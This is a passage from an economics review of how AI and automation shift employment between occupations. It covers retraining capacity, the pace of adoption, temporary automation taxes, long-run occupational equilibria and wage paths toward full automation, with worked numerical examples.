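Here x is the generation's employment in the new activity relative to the old one, and ω is relative pay, both as percentage changes. The term q_g adds up the relative pay that the generation expected over its career when it started work, with later years counting for less. η measures how strongly all workers respond to current pay, and it is low when skills are highly specific. People choose their skills only once, when they start work, and ψ measures how strongly that choice responds to expected pay.

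Suppose a technology raises relative demand by 30% at unchanged pay, and each 1% rise in relative pay reduces relative demand by 3%. Suppose also that each 1% rise in relative pay increases relative employment by 3% in the long run, as newcomers choose their skills in response.

| | Incumbents can't switch (η = 0) | Incumbents switch easily (η = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in relative pay | 10% | 5% |
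| Immediate rise in relative employment | 0% | 15% |
| Long-run rise in relative pay | 5% | 3.3% |
| Long-run rise in relative employment | 15% | 20% |

Three-quarters of the employment change happens at once when incumbents switch easily, but all of it has to come from newcomers when they can't. If 2.5% of the workforce is replaced each year and people discount the future at 5%, half the change takes about 18 years in that second case. It would take 28 years if every new generation chose the long-run mix of skills, but pay in the new occupations is highest at the start, so the first generations enter them in larger numbers.

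In their own calibration, Adão and colleagues find that raising η from 0 to 3 reduces the welfare loss from the slow transition by a third. However, the young people in their model may be too well informed. They respond as soon as the technology arrives, and employment grows fastest at the beginning. The American data show no clear growth for 20 years. Such a delay could have occurred if school leavers watched what happened to earlier graduates before choosing a course.

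### Planning or following rules

The two approaches differ most on unemployment, which can peak during the transition in the network model. The models of Humlum, Fan and Adão and colleagues have no such peak, because anyone willing to accept the going wage has a job. In those models, the same shock would instead lower pay in the shrinking occupations. The network model leaves out lower pay, which caused most of the long-term damage to displaced workers in Pennsylvania. Bocquet's model, which combines planning with job search, can represent both unemployment and lower pay.

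The models also differ in what they predict before the shock arrives. If workers plan ahead, they start to leave a threatened occupation, and young people avoid it, while employers still want as many workers as ever. In the network model, nothing happens until employers change their target demand. It is plausible that workers anticipate a tariff cut with a published date. Workers in Humlum's model, however, know the whole future path of robot costs from about 1990 onwards, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. AI exposure scores differ so much that even people who plan carefully could leave the wrong occupations.

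Chaudhuri and McLaren find that announcing a trade reform early narrows the gap between winners and losers, because any worker might be in either industry by the time the reform takes effect. Depending on the reform, early notice can leave all workers better off or all of them worse off.

The two approaches also identify different losers. In planning models, the losers include older workers who stay in a shrinking occupation at lower pay and people whose pay falls when newcomers arrive. The network model does not include age or changes in pay, but it can show which particular occupations offer a way out and which fill up with workers displaced from elsewhere. Humlum's six groups and Fan's 15 are too broad to show this.

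For a technology that spreads over several decades, I would put more weight on the planning models, since pay, retirement and young people's choices have time to bring about most of the shift between occupations. The planning models are a poor guide to a change so fast that employers dismiss people before they can find other jobs, whereas the network model at least represents those people.

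## Adoption speed, retraining limits and the case for slowing down

Fast automation brings its benefits sooner, but gives workers less time to retire, retrain or move before employers cut their jobs. A government could slow automation, for instance by taxing it for a few decades. Whether that would help depends on how much damage the speed itself causes.

### The same automation at two speeds

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) isolates the effect of speed by fixing the total amount of automation. In the model, machines eventually take over work equal to 35% of all jobs, and a tenth of this has already happened. Another 31.5% of the workforce therefore lose their jobs in the model, however quickly employers adopt the technology.

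Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as in the network model. Let a be the share of the eventual automation that employers have already adopted. It grows at the rate

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where κ is the speed of adoption. The flow of newly displaced workers is 0.35 times this rate. Since a(1 − a) is never more than a quarter, displacement peaks at 0.35κ/4 of the workforce a year, when adoption is half complete. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 2 ln 9 / κ years.

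| | Slower path (κ = 0.3) | Faster path (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time until adoption is half complete | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Peak displacement, share of the workforce a year | 2.6% | 8.75% |

### A ceiling on retraining

Displaced workers in the model join a queue for retraining, which stands for everything that gets people back to work, including courses, licences, counselling and help with moving. The system can return at most Z workers a year to employment. If U people are in the queue, then

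successful completions per year = Z(1 − exp(−1.26U/Z))

Without congestion, people would finish retraining at a rate of 1.26 a year, or after about nine and a half months on average. The curve has the same shape as the hiring formula in the network model, with training capacity in place of vacancies. In the main scenario, Levy Yeyati sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slower path.

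| People in the queue, share of the workforce | Completions per year, share of the workforce | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

As adoption rises from 10% to 90%, 28% of the workforce lose their jobs on either path. In that time, the system can return up to 38% of the workforce to employment on the slower path but at most 11.5% on the faster one, which makes a long queue unavoidable on the faster path.

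People in the queue can also leave the labour force for good, for example through disability insurance or early retirement. Each person occasionally gets the chance to leave, and does so if leaving is worth more to her than waiting. A long queue makes waiting less attractive because a new job is further away. The job may also pay less, because many retrained workers arrive at about the same time and push wages down.

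On the slower adoption path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% on the faster path. The difference is nearly 6% of the whole workforce, although machines end up doing the same work in both cases.

### How large a gain would justify the faster path?

Productivity rises sooner on the faster path, with adoption half complete about five years earlier. Levy Yeyati calculates that, if only market output counts, full adoption would have to raise productivity by 12.0% for this earlier gain to outweigh the extra losses from the transition. Of this, 8.1 points make up for the lost work of people who leave the labour force, and 3.8 points for time in the queue.

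But people who stop working can rest, look after relatives or do things for themselves. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment in which Mas and Pallais offered job applicants different combinations of hours and pay. This reduces the social loss from the exits to 42% of its earlier value, or 3.4 points, and the break-even gain falls to 7.2%.

For comparison, he uses OECD estimates that imply a productivity gain of 4.1% to 9.4% over ten years, and an estimate of 1.4% based on workers' reported hours. Only the highest of these would justify the faster path in the main scenario. Newer AI systems may well raise productivity by more than these estimates, but they may also displace more people. If machines took over 45% of the work instead of 35%, the break-even gain would rise to 9.9%. Scaling up the OECD range in proportion gives 5.2% to 12.0%,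 so the faster path would still be justified only near the top of the range.

The answer also depends on how many people the system can retrain:

| Maximum retrained per year, share of the workforce | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

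As retraining places become scarcer, the case for slowing down first strengthens and then weakens. It weakens because, when places are very scarce, many displaced workers leave the labour force even on the slower path. At a capacity of 1.31%, for example, 24% leave on the slower path and 45% on the faster one. A low break-even gain can therefore mean either that a country copes well with fast automation or that it copes badly at any speed.

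### What one more displaced worker costs the others

An employer who dismisses someone also lengthens the wait for everyone already in the queue for retraining. When 5% of the workforce are waiting, each person finishes at a rate of 0.48 a year, but adding one more person raises total completions by only 0.11 a year because the system is nearly full. The people already waiting lose the other 0.37 completions a year. Economists call harm like this, which falls on people outside the decision, an externality.

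Levy Yeyati estimates that a worker displaced at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker bears 1.22 years of that cost, and other people in the queue bear the remaining 1.29. Doubling the system's capacity would reduce the cost to others to 0.31 years, and halving capacity would raise it to 1.85.

If the same employer waited five years, the total cost would fall to 1.22 years of earnings, partly because the queue would be shorter and partly because later costs count for less. Waiting would therefore save society 1.29 years of earnings. An employer who pays none of this cost will automate immediately for any profit, even when waiting would be better overall.

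Some evidence suggests that helping one job seeker can hurt another. Levy Yeyati cites a randomized experiment by Crépon and colleagues in which job-search assistance made people who did not receive it less likely to find work. This happened because the two groups were competing for the same jobs, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining systems get congested.

### Which numbers come from data

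Levy Yeyati chose the model's parameters to reproduce the 8% exit rate on the slower path, using a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced Americans, so the rate is not a prediction. In the survey, the rate was 4% among those under 35 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67. He took the speed of retraining without congestion from records of about 90,000 training spells. He estimated how strongly people respond when waiting becomes less attractive from a study of unemployment benefits during the Great Recession. In that study, ten extra weeks of benefits reduced the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labour force from 9.3% to about 8.8%. He assumed that a quarter of this response was permanent.

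The most important inputs are assumptions:

- the 35% of work that machines eventually take over
- the maximum number of people the system can retrain each year
- the shape of the congestion curve
- the two adoption speeds

Replacing the congestion curve with another common one hardly changes the break-even gain. The share of work that machines take over matters much more. At 25%, the break-even gain would be only 3.8%. Nobody has measured retraining capacity, which Levy Yeyati calls the main empirical limitation.

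The model also assumes that automating 35% of tasks displaces 35% of workers. But employers can automate part of a job and keep the worker. They can also shrink an occupation through ordinary turnover, which the model leaves out. At the midpoint, 17.5% of the workforce still do work that machines will take over. If 10% of them retire or move elsewhere each year, as in the earlier hiring-freeze example, departures cover two-thirds of the cuts on the slower path but only a fifth on the faster one. The model therefore probably overstates how many people lose their jobs on both paths, but it may understate the benefit of going slowly.

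Another simplification is that all workers join the same queue and can move into the same group of jobs. This leaves out the mismatch between occupations that the network model includes.

### Does retraining work?

Capacity matters only if retraining helps the people who get it. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares workers who took courses funded by the main American workforce programme with similar workers who received only job-search help. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common AI-exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks.

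Hyman and colleagues found that training raised the earnings of workers from exposed occupations by about $1,470 a quarter, 25% less than the gain for workers from less exposed occupations, such as movers and packagers. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general courses.

A revised version from August 2026 covers 1.9 million training spells between 2012 and 2024. In it, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI.

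These are large gains for workers with fairly low incomes, but they may not carry over to a wave of automation. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only ask for help finding a job, even if they look similar in the data. The gains were also largest when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate may be worth more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. In a wave of layoffs, employers would have plenty of applicants.

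Scale is another problem. This programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year. Levy Yeyati's main scenario would require the United States to return more than 4 million people a year to work at full capacity, though most of them could return without this programme. If millions of clerks retrained for the same less exposed occupations, they would compete with each other for jobs, and each would probably gain less.

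### When displaced workers can't borrow

Automation can also be too fast for a reason that has nothing to do with crowded courses. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers are slow to find better work and can't borrow in the meantime. The argument goes as follows:

1. Automation lowers pay in some occupations and raises it in others.
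2. Workers in the automated occupations can move, but it takes years. Their income falls, then partly recovers.
3. They would like to borrow against their future income, but lenders won't let them borrow enough.
4. They therefore value money now much more than money later.
5. Firms weigh early costs against later profits using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely.
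6. The government can't simply make up the difference, because it is hard to identify the right people and pay them at the right time.

Suppose a former clerk can spend $30,000 this year and expects to spend $40,000 in five years. Slower automation would give her $1,000 more this year but $1,200 less in five years. If a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to her at any income, the later $1,200 is worth only $900 to her now, so she would accept the trade. Discounted at a 2% interest rate instead, the $1,200 is worth $1,087 today, which would make the trade look like a loss.

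Both frictions are necessary for this result. If the clerk could borrow freely at 2%, she would value the two payments as the firm does. If she could change occupation immediately, her pay might still fall permanently, but she would have no higher future pay to borrow against.

Beraja and Zorzi show that, in their basic model, a tax on automation combined with measures that limit how many people move can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. The argument for slowing automation therefore doesn't depend on a wish to reduce inequality. This result is stronger than showing that the winners from automation gain less than the losers lose.

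They then fitted a more detailed model to American data on the decline of routine jobs since 1980. Without intervention, half of the automation happens in 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to nearly 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25, because it is no longer needed once workers have moved.

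| Group | Change in welfare from the tax |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The percentages are equivalent to permanent changes in consumption. Some people lose in this version because the government has only the tax and cannot compensate them by influencing who moves where.

The overall gain of 0.20% is small, and far below the estimate of about 4% that Beraja and Zorzi gave in the 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation*. The published estimate stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when they change individual assumptions. But they found larger gains when pay in automated occupations fell behind faster than it did historically, which could happen with AI.

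To help the affected workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay them directly an average of about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, the American programme for workers displaced by trade had a budget of $551 million in 2022.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

The borrowing argument is strongest for people with few savings, such as cashiers and drivers. Beraja and Zorzi themselves doubt that it applies as well to language models, because these tend to affect skilled, better-paid workers who can borrow more easily. A lawyer with savings, for example, can get through two bad years without cutting her spending much.

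Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, provide some support for this doubt. They scored 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt. But 3.3 million workers, 2.5% of those in the sample, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. These workers mostly do clerical and administrative work.

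The case for slowing AI on these grounds therefore seems weaker than it was for earlier automation, but it still applies to clerks. A tax on software that replaces clerical work would fit the argument better than a tax on AI in general. The queue in Levy Yeyati's model is a separate problem, because savings help people wait for a place but don't create more places.

### A formula for a temporary tax

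*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) starts from inequality instead. In its model, the government wants to help workers hit by a new technology because an extra dollar is worth more to these workers than to others. If it could pay only them, it would have no reason to tax the technology. In practice it can't easily tell whether someone lost income because of automation or for some other reason. The American trade programme again shows how difficult this is, since its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar that workers lost to import competition.

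A tax on machines can help these workers without the government having to identify them. In the model, people who still compete with a machine can earn no more than it would cost to have the machine do the work. A 10% tax on the machine therefore raises their pay by 10%.

The best tax rate in a given year is the sum, over all groups of workers, of

(the group's total wages / spending on the technology) × (how much more a dollar is worth to the group than to the average person) × (how much the group's pay falls when use of the technology rises by 1%)

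Suppose clerks earn $100 billion in total and employers spend $50 billion on software that competes with them. A dollar is worth 20% more to a clerk than to the average person, and 1% more software lowers clerks' pay by 0.1%. The clerks' part of the tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 4%. Ten years later, half of that wage bill has gone because clerks have moved to other work, and spending on software has doubled. The same calculation now gives 1%. (Other workers add a little to the tax, because they gain from the software and need the money less.)

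In the long run the tax falls to zero because nobody remains in the affected jobs. If the tax also makes workers less eager to leave those jobs, the government should phase it out sooner and may later have to subsidize the technology to encourage them to move.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to American routine jobs from 1986. By 2007, the incomes of people who had held such jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of comparable workers. The model matches this gap when just 2.7% of affected workers move to other work each year, not counting generational turnover. The best tax starts at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks. If it starts at 7%, it falls to 2.5% by 2010.

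Without the tax, workers in the affected jobs lose 1% to 3% of their welfare and everyone else gains 8%. The tax raises the affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points, generally enough to turn their loss into a gain, and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on values, since the formula gives more weight to people with less to spend. The existing tax and benefit system provides some insurance, and accounting for it makes the best tax smaller and shorter-lived.

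### Taxing a technology or delaying it

Lehr and Restrepo find that developing the technology more slowly would make workers worse off. When they made the technology behind routine automation improve at half the speed, overall welfare fell by 0.42%, even with no tax in place.

In the invoice example from the task framework, a clerk checks an invoice for $2. A small tax stops employers from using software that costs $1.95, which wastes only five cents per invoice. Employers who pay $1.40 for better software keep using it and pay the tax, which the government can return to households. If slower progress means that the better software costs $1.60 instead, society loses 20 cents on every invoice and the government collects nothing.

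A temporary tax on AI use and a limit on AI research therefore affect workers very differently, though people may want to limit research for other reasons, such as safety. The distinction matters less in Levy Yeyati's model, where the costs depend mainly on when jobs are lost. He doesn't calculate the best policy.

The prices developers charge also affect how fast employers adopt AI. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, conclude that an AI company that values everyone's welfare as well as profit should charge closer to what the service costs to provide, because the gains from wider use outweigh concerns about inequality. Only a company that puts special weight on a stable labour market should charge more than the most profitable price, and only in the short run. These results weaken the case for an AI tax, since a developer that charges well above cost already discourages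 use.

### What exactly would the government tax?

A tax on automation is easiest to collect when the machine has one obvious purpose. Beraja and Zorzi give several examples: Nevada introduced a tax on transport companies that use self-driving vehicles, South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, and the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed taxing shops that install automated checkouts. The American tax code, in contrast, seems to favour automation, so a government could begin by suspending subsidies.

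They acknowledge that it may be harder to identify AI software that displaces workers. A hospital might use the same language model to replace billing clerks and to help nurses write up their notes. Taxing the subscription would discourage both uses. Lehr and Restrepo's results suggest the task is even harder, because the best tax rate varies between occupations. For 1996, in the mildest case, it is 4.5% on technology that replaces clerks and 6.1% on technology that replaces production workers.

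Beraja and Zorzi suggest making firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes when they lay people off because of automation. The charge would fall on dismissals rather than on useful software. But employers have often shrunk occupations by hiring fewer people, which the charge would not cover. It could even encourage firms to hire less, since they would owe nothing for workers they never hired.

### When other countries keep automating

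None of these models includes foreign competitors who automate while domestic firms wait. If a country taxes claims-processing software, its insurers may lose customers to foreign firms that use it, or send the work abroad. Claims clerks could then lose their jobs anyway, and the country would also lose the productivity gain. The risk is greater for services that firms can sell online than for supermarket checkouts.

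Lehr and Restrepo's formula treats imports the same way as machines, since both replace domestic workers at lower cost. For Chinese imports after 1991, it gives a temporary tax that starts at 6% to 15%. A government that wanted to slow automation in an industry open to trade might therefore need a temporary tariff as well, and other countries could retaliate.

Expanding retraining doesn't have this drawback, because a country can do it whatever its competitors decide. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling capacity lowers the break-even gain for the faster path from 7.2% to 3.4%, which is below even the lower OECD estimate. Expanding capacity by 5% a year from its original level lowers the break-even gain only to 6.5%, because much of the new capacity arrives after the queue for retraining has peaked. Courses would therefore have to expand before layoffs peak, when governments still can't be sure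 which occupations will need them.

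## Where the occupational distribution settles

Three factors determine which occupations will still need workers once a technology has spread: how much more people buy when an occupation's output gets cheaper, how easily machines can replace its workers, and how easily those workers can switch occupations. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, combine these three factors in a short formula.

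### Demand, replacement and mobility

Their model compares the labour market before better machines arrive with the labour market after wages have adjusted and everyone works in the occupation where they earn most. It leaves out time altogether, so it describes the destination but not the path. In the simplest version,

change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative unit cost

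Both changes compare one occupation with another. They are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small.

- σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. When it is high, employers readily replace one with the other.
- ψ is the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output, written here without the minus sign.
- κ is the reallocation elasticity, the percentage by which an occupation's relative employment rises when its relative wage rises by 1%.

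Suppose σ is 2 and ψ is 1, and software makes clerical output 10% cheaper relative to other output. If wages stay the same, employers need about 20% less clerical labour per unit (σ × 10%) but sell about 10% more units (ψ × 10%), so they want roughly 10% less clerical labour overall. Clerks' pay then falls until supply meets demand. For each 1% fall in pay, employers want 2% more clerical labour and workers supply (κ − 1)% less. The supply figure is κ − 1 rather than κ because the workers who leave tend to be less good at the job than those who stay, so the labour supplied falls by less than the number of workers. If κ is 1.5, pay has to fall by about 10 / (2 + 0.5), or 4%. If κ is 5, it falls by about 10 / (2 + 4), or under 2%.

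| Reallocation elasticity κ | Clerks' relative wage | Clerks' relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −4.1% | −6.1% |
| 5 | −1.7% | −8.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | −10.0% |

Easier movement between occupations makes the wage loss smaller and the change in employment larger. If σ and ψ are equal, neither clerks' relative pay nor their number changes. If ψ is larger than σ, the same software raises both. Bessen's account of textiles has a similar break-even elasticity.

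The wage in this formula is the pay for a given amount of skilled work. Average pay per clerk wouldn't fall relative to other occupations, because the less productive clerks leave. Pay statistics might therefore not show the loss at all.

### Carpena and Galle's results for AI

To apply the model to language models, Carpena and Galle estimated reallocation elasticities from American data for 2000 to 2007. The elasticity for moves between similar occupations, κ, is 4.7 for workers under 33 and 2.9 for those over 46. Older workers probably move less readily, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure from these figures.

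Nobody has measured σ for language models. Carpena and Galle assume values between 0.9 and 3, with higher values for occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude instead of working on them with it. They take the size of the shock from an experiment in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants 25% faster, and scale it by each occupation's exposure.

Real wages rise in all nine broad occupations, from 3.5% for scientific technicians to 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers. The technicians' share of employment shrinks by 2.5%, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5%. In a version of the model with unemployment and flexible hours, total real income rises by 8.8%. About half of that increase comes from higher hourly pay, and the rest from more people working and longer hours. High-school dropouts gain the most, at 9.3%.

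These shifts are small for a technology that worries so many people. One reason is that the nine categories are very broad, so a payroll clerk who becomes a receptionist isn't counted as changing occupation. Another is that GPT-4, released in 2023, is far weaker than current models. The ranking of occupations seems more useful than the size of the changes.

### When AI makes tasks easier

AI can also let less skilled people do work that used to be beyond them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and model it alongside automation and augmentation (making everyone faster at a task). Workers in their model have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Someone who falls one point short of a task's requirement in one skill, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at that task.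 Simplification lowers the requirement, so it helps people who fall short and does little for those who already met it.

In the model's moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% in the long run, and the 90–10 ratio, which is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th, falls by 24%. Augmentation raises average wages by about 22% and automation by 8%, while simplification lowers them by 3% because people learn less from easier work. Inequality would rise slightly without simplification.

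The average gain is much less certain than the fall in inequality. It was 21% in the January 2026 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026). When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of putting AI to use, which they estimate at about a quarter of a worker's output, the average gain drops from 28% to 0.3%, but the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%. They based their estimate on surveys from 2024, and the cost will probably decline as firms gain experience, so 0.3% looks too low for the long run. The fall in inequality depends on their measure of simplification, for which they asked language models how far AI could lower each task's skill requirements.

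In Carpena and Galle's formula, relative pay and relative employment move together. When automation simplifies a job, they often move in opposite directions, because more people can now do it. Architecture and engineering is among the groups with the largest gains in employment share and the largest falls in average pay. Building cleaning has the largest rise in pay but loses workers. The total wage bill for office and administrative support falls, even though wages in general rise. A growing occupation may therefore be disappointing to enter, at least for people who trained for years to qualify.

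### Same occupation, different job

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, look at what happens to workers when part of their job disappears. In their example, four tasks take up 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the working day. If machines take over the first, the others expand in proportion, to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. Apart from any effect on the whole occupation, a worker's pay then changes by

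share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

If a clerk is about 30% more productive at the automated task than at the rest of her job, her pay falls by about 6% (0.2 × 30%). A colleague with the opposite strengths gains about 6%, even though both have the same occupation and exposure score.

Freund and Mann estimated Americans' skills at 38 kinds of task from their wages and choices of occupation, then simulated language models taking over part of each task. In the simulation, moderate exposure benefits workers on average, while high exposure harms them. Both the largest gains and the largest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are "trapped" because pay also falls in the occupations they would be most likely to move to. Some workers from other occupations gain by moving into the exposed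 ones, because the task that had kept them out is now automated.

Freund and Mann's prediction about who loses has changed between versions. Their October 2025 model held the price of each occupation's output fixed, and their 2026 model lets prices adjust. With fixed prices, they found that workers specialized in processing information left exposed office jobs and suffered large wage losses, while many of those who stayed gained.

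Freund and Mann expect social skills to become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, whereas Althoff and Reichardt find that verbal and social skills lose value while mathematical skills hold up relatively well. Both teams find that manual skills do well and that low earners gain more than high earners. Their agreement makes these two results more believable than either team's conclusions about other skills.

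### Why a good long run can follow a costly transition

A comparison of two steady states leaves out workers whose careers span the transition. People who start their careers after the change choose an occupation knowing what it pays, but a 55-year-old clerk chose hers decades earlier. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, future entrants gain the equivalent of a 37% rise in wages on average, and most gain between 30% and 42%. Current workers' gains range more widely, from 15% to 45%, and vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have the right skills.

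Even the lower end of that range is a large gain, but their model makes the transition look easier than it would be. As they point out, it has no unemployment. In the model, changing occupation costs the equivalent of 29% of one year's wage, whereas the later trade studies estimate the average cost of changing industry at more than a year's wages. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ in how strongly people respond to pay, but a higher cost would leave more people in the wrong occupation for longer.

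A favourable long-run estimate of average pay is also no evidence against large losses for many workers along the way. Suppose AI raises all wages by 4%, roughly what Carpena and Galle find, but displaced workers then earn a quarter less than they otherwise would, like those in Pennsylvania. A displaced worker ends up 22% worse off than before (1.04 × 0.75 = 0.78), but average pay still rises as long as fewer than about 15% of workers are displaced.

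### Whether new tasks keep pace

The models above mostly hold the list of tasks fixed, but new tasks matter a great deal over a century. Acemoglu and colleagues count their creation as one of four kinds of technological change, alongside automation and improvements in labour and in capital. Under the rough rule from the task framework, demand for labour grows in line with output if workers gain new tasks as fast as they lose old ones. If automation removes 1% of workers' tasks each year and new tasks add only 0.5%, demand for labour falls behind output by 0.5% a year, or about 14% over 30 years.

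In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy has some tendency to correct itself when automation outpaces the creation of new work for people. Labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, so firms gain less from automating the next task and more from inventing work that people do better. The correction can be slow, and it works only while there is such work to invent.

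*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) tracked the job titles that American census officials added to their lists over the decades. It found that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. But the new work has not appeared in the same parts of the labour market that lost work. Until about 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The paper also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than before, while innovations that complement workers have not raised it any more strongly.

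The condition on new tasks therefore applies only to total demand for labour, which can stay stable while clerks lose tasks every year and nurses gain them.

AI could also break the historical pattern. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs only recombine very small, unchanging tasks that people could already do. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new task in a database of occupations, but it consists of deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging it. If machines can do each of those steps, they can do the new job as soon as it exists. This is a serious objection to using the 1940–2018 record as a guide, although it matters much less while machines still fail at some of the steps.

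### When the path changes the destination

In Carpena and Galle's model, the speed of change can't affect where employment settles, but in reality it might, because people who stop working or lose their skills aren't available when demand recovers.

In Levy Yeyati's simulation, faster adoption of the same technology drives more displaced workers out of the labour force permanently, so fewer people are employed. This effect lasts for decades but should eventually fade, because the people who left would have retired anyway and the next generation enters without having waited in the queue of displaced workers.

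Lost skills could do more lasting damage, because people learn much of their work from others or by doing it. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers build skills by performing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so simplifying tasks weakens the workforce's skills, especially verbal and technical ones. They cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI slowed learning. Suppose law firms stop hiring juniors for ten years because software reviews the documents. If the firms later need more senior lawyers for work the software can't do, few people will have the experience, and training more will take another decade.

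A shortage like this can also sustain itself, as in Restrepo Mesa's account of skill mismatch. Two countries with the same technology could end up with different mixes of occupations if only one kept training people through the transition. Freund and Mann rule this out in their model by assuming that skills never change. Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect would be for AI.

### A target that keeps moving

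Employment can settle only if demand stops changing, or changes slowly enough for workers to keep up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. Employers adopt new capabilities much more slowly, so demand won't change at the same rate, but there is little sign that AI capabilities are levelling off.

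Suppose employers want to shift another 1% of the workforce from one group of occupations to another each year, and workers close a tenth of the gap between the jobs they hold and the jobs employers want filled, in line with Bocquet's reallocation time of about ten years. The gap grows until 10% of the workforce is in the wrong occupation. At that point, the tenth who move each year match the 1% that employers newly want to shift, so the gap stays constant. If demand shifts by 2% a year, the permanent gap is 20%, and it keeps growing if the pace of change keeps rising.

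The economy in this example never reaches a steady state, though it can still be in equilibrium. Long-run models are still useful because they show the direction employment is moving. But employment may never reach the endpoint they predict, and the costs of the transition become ongoing.

### If machines can do all work

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do everything people can do. Korinek and Suh model the approach to it by ranking tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. A rising threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those they can't. They assume that

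- tasks are complements, so more of one is a poor substitute for another
- machines and people are perfect substitutes in any task below the threshold
- progress in automation does not depend on wages.

The table gives an example with one unit of labour, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and a fixed amount of capital. One unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour in any task that machines can do. Without machines, people would earn a wage of 1.

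| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines produce plenty of some things while only people can produce the rest. They fall once too many people compete for the remaining tasks. With three units of capital, this happens well before machines can do everything. With nine units, wages at 75% automation are four times as high as with three. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once automation is complete, extra capital no longer raises wages, because machines and workers are then interchangeable.

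Whether the economy gets there depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. If there is no limit to their difficulty and enough of them are very hard, people always have work and wages may rise forever. In a later abstract, Korinek and Suh state the condition more simply, saying that automation has to proceed slowly enough. If human abilities have a limit, machines pass it in finite time and wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five or twenty years brings much faster growth and a collapse in wages. In another, a burst of automation pushes wages down until capital catches up, and then they rise again.

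Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replace any kind of work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not expand and might include hospitality, crafts or live performance. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

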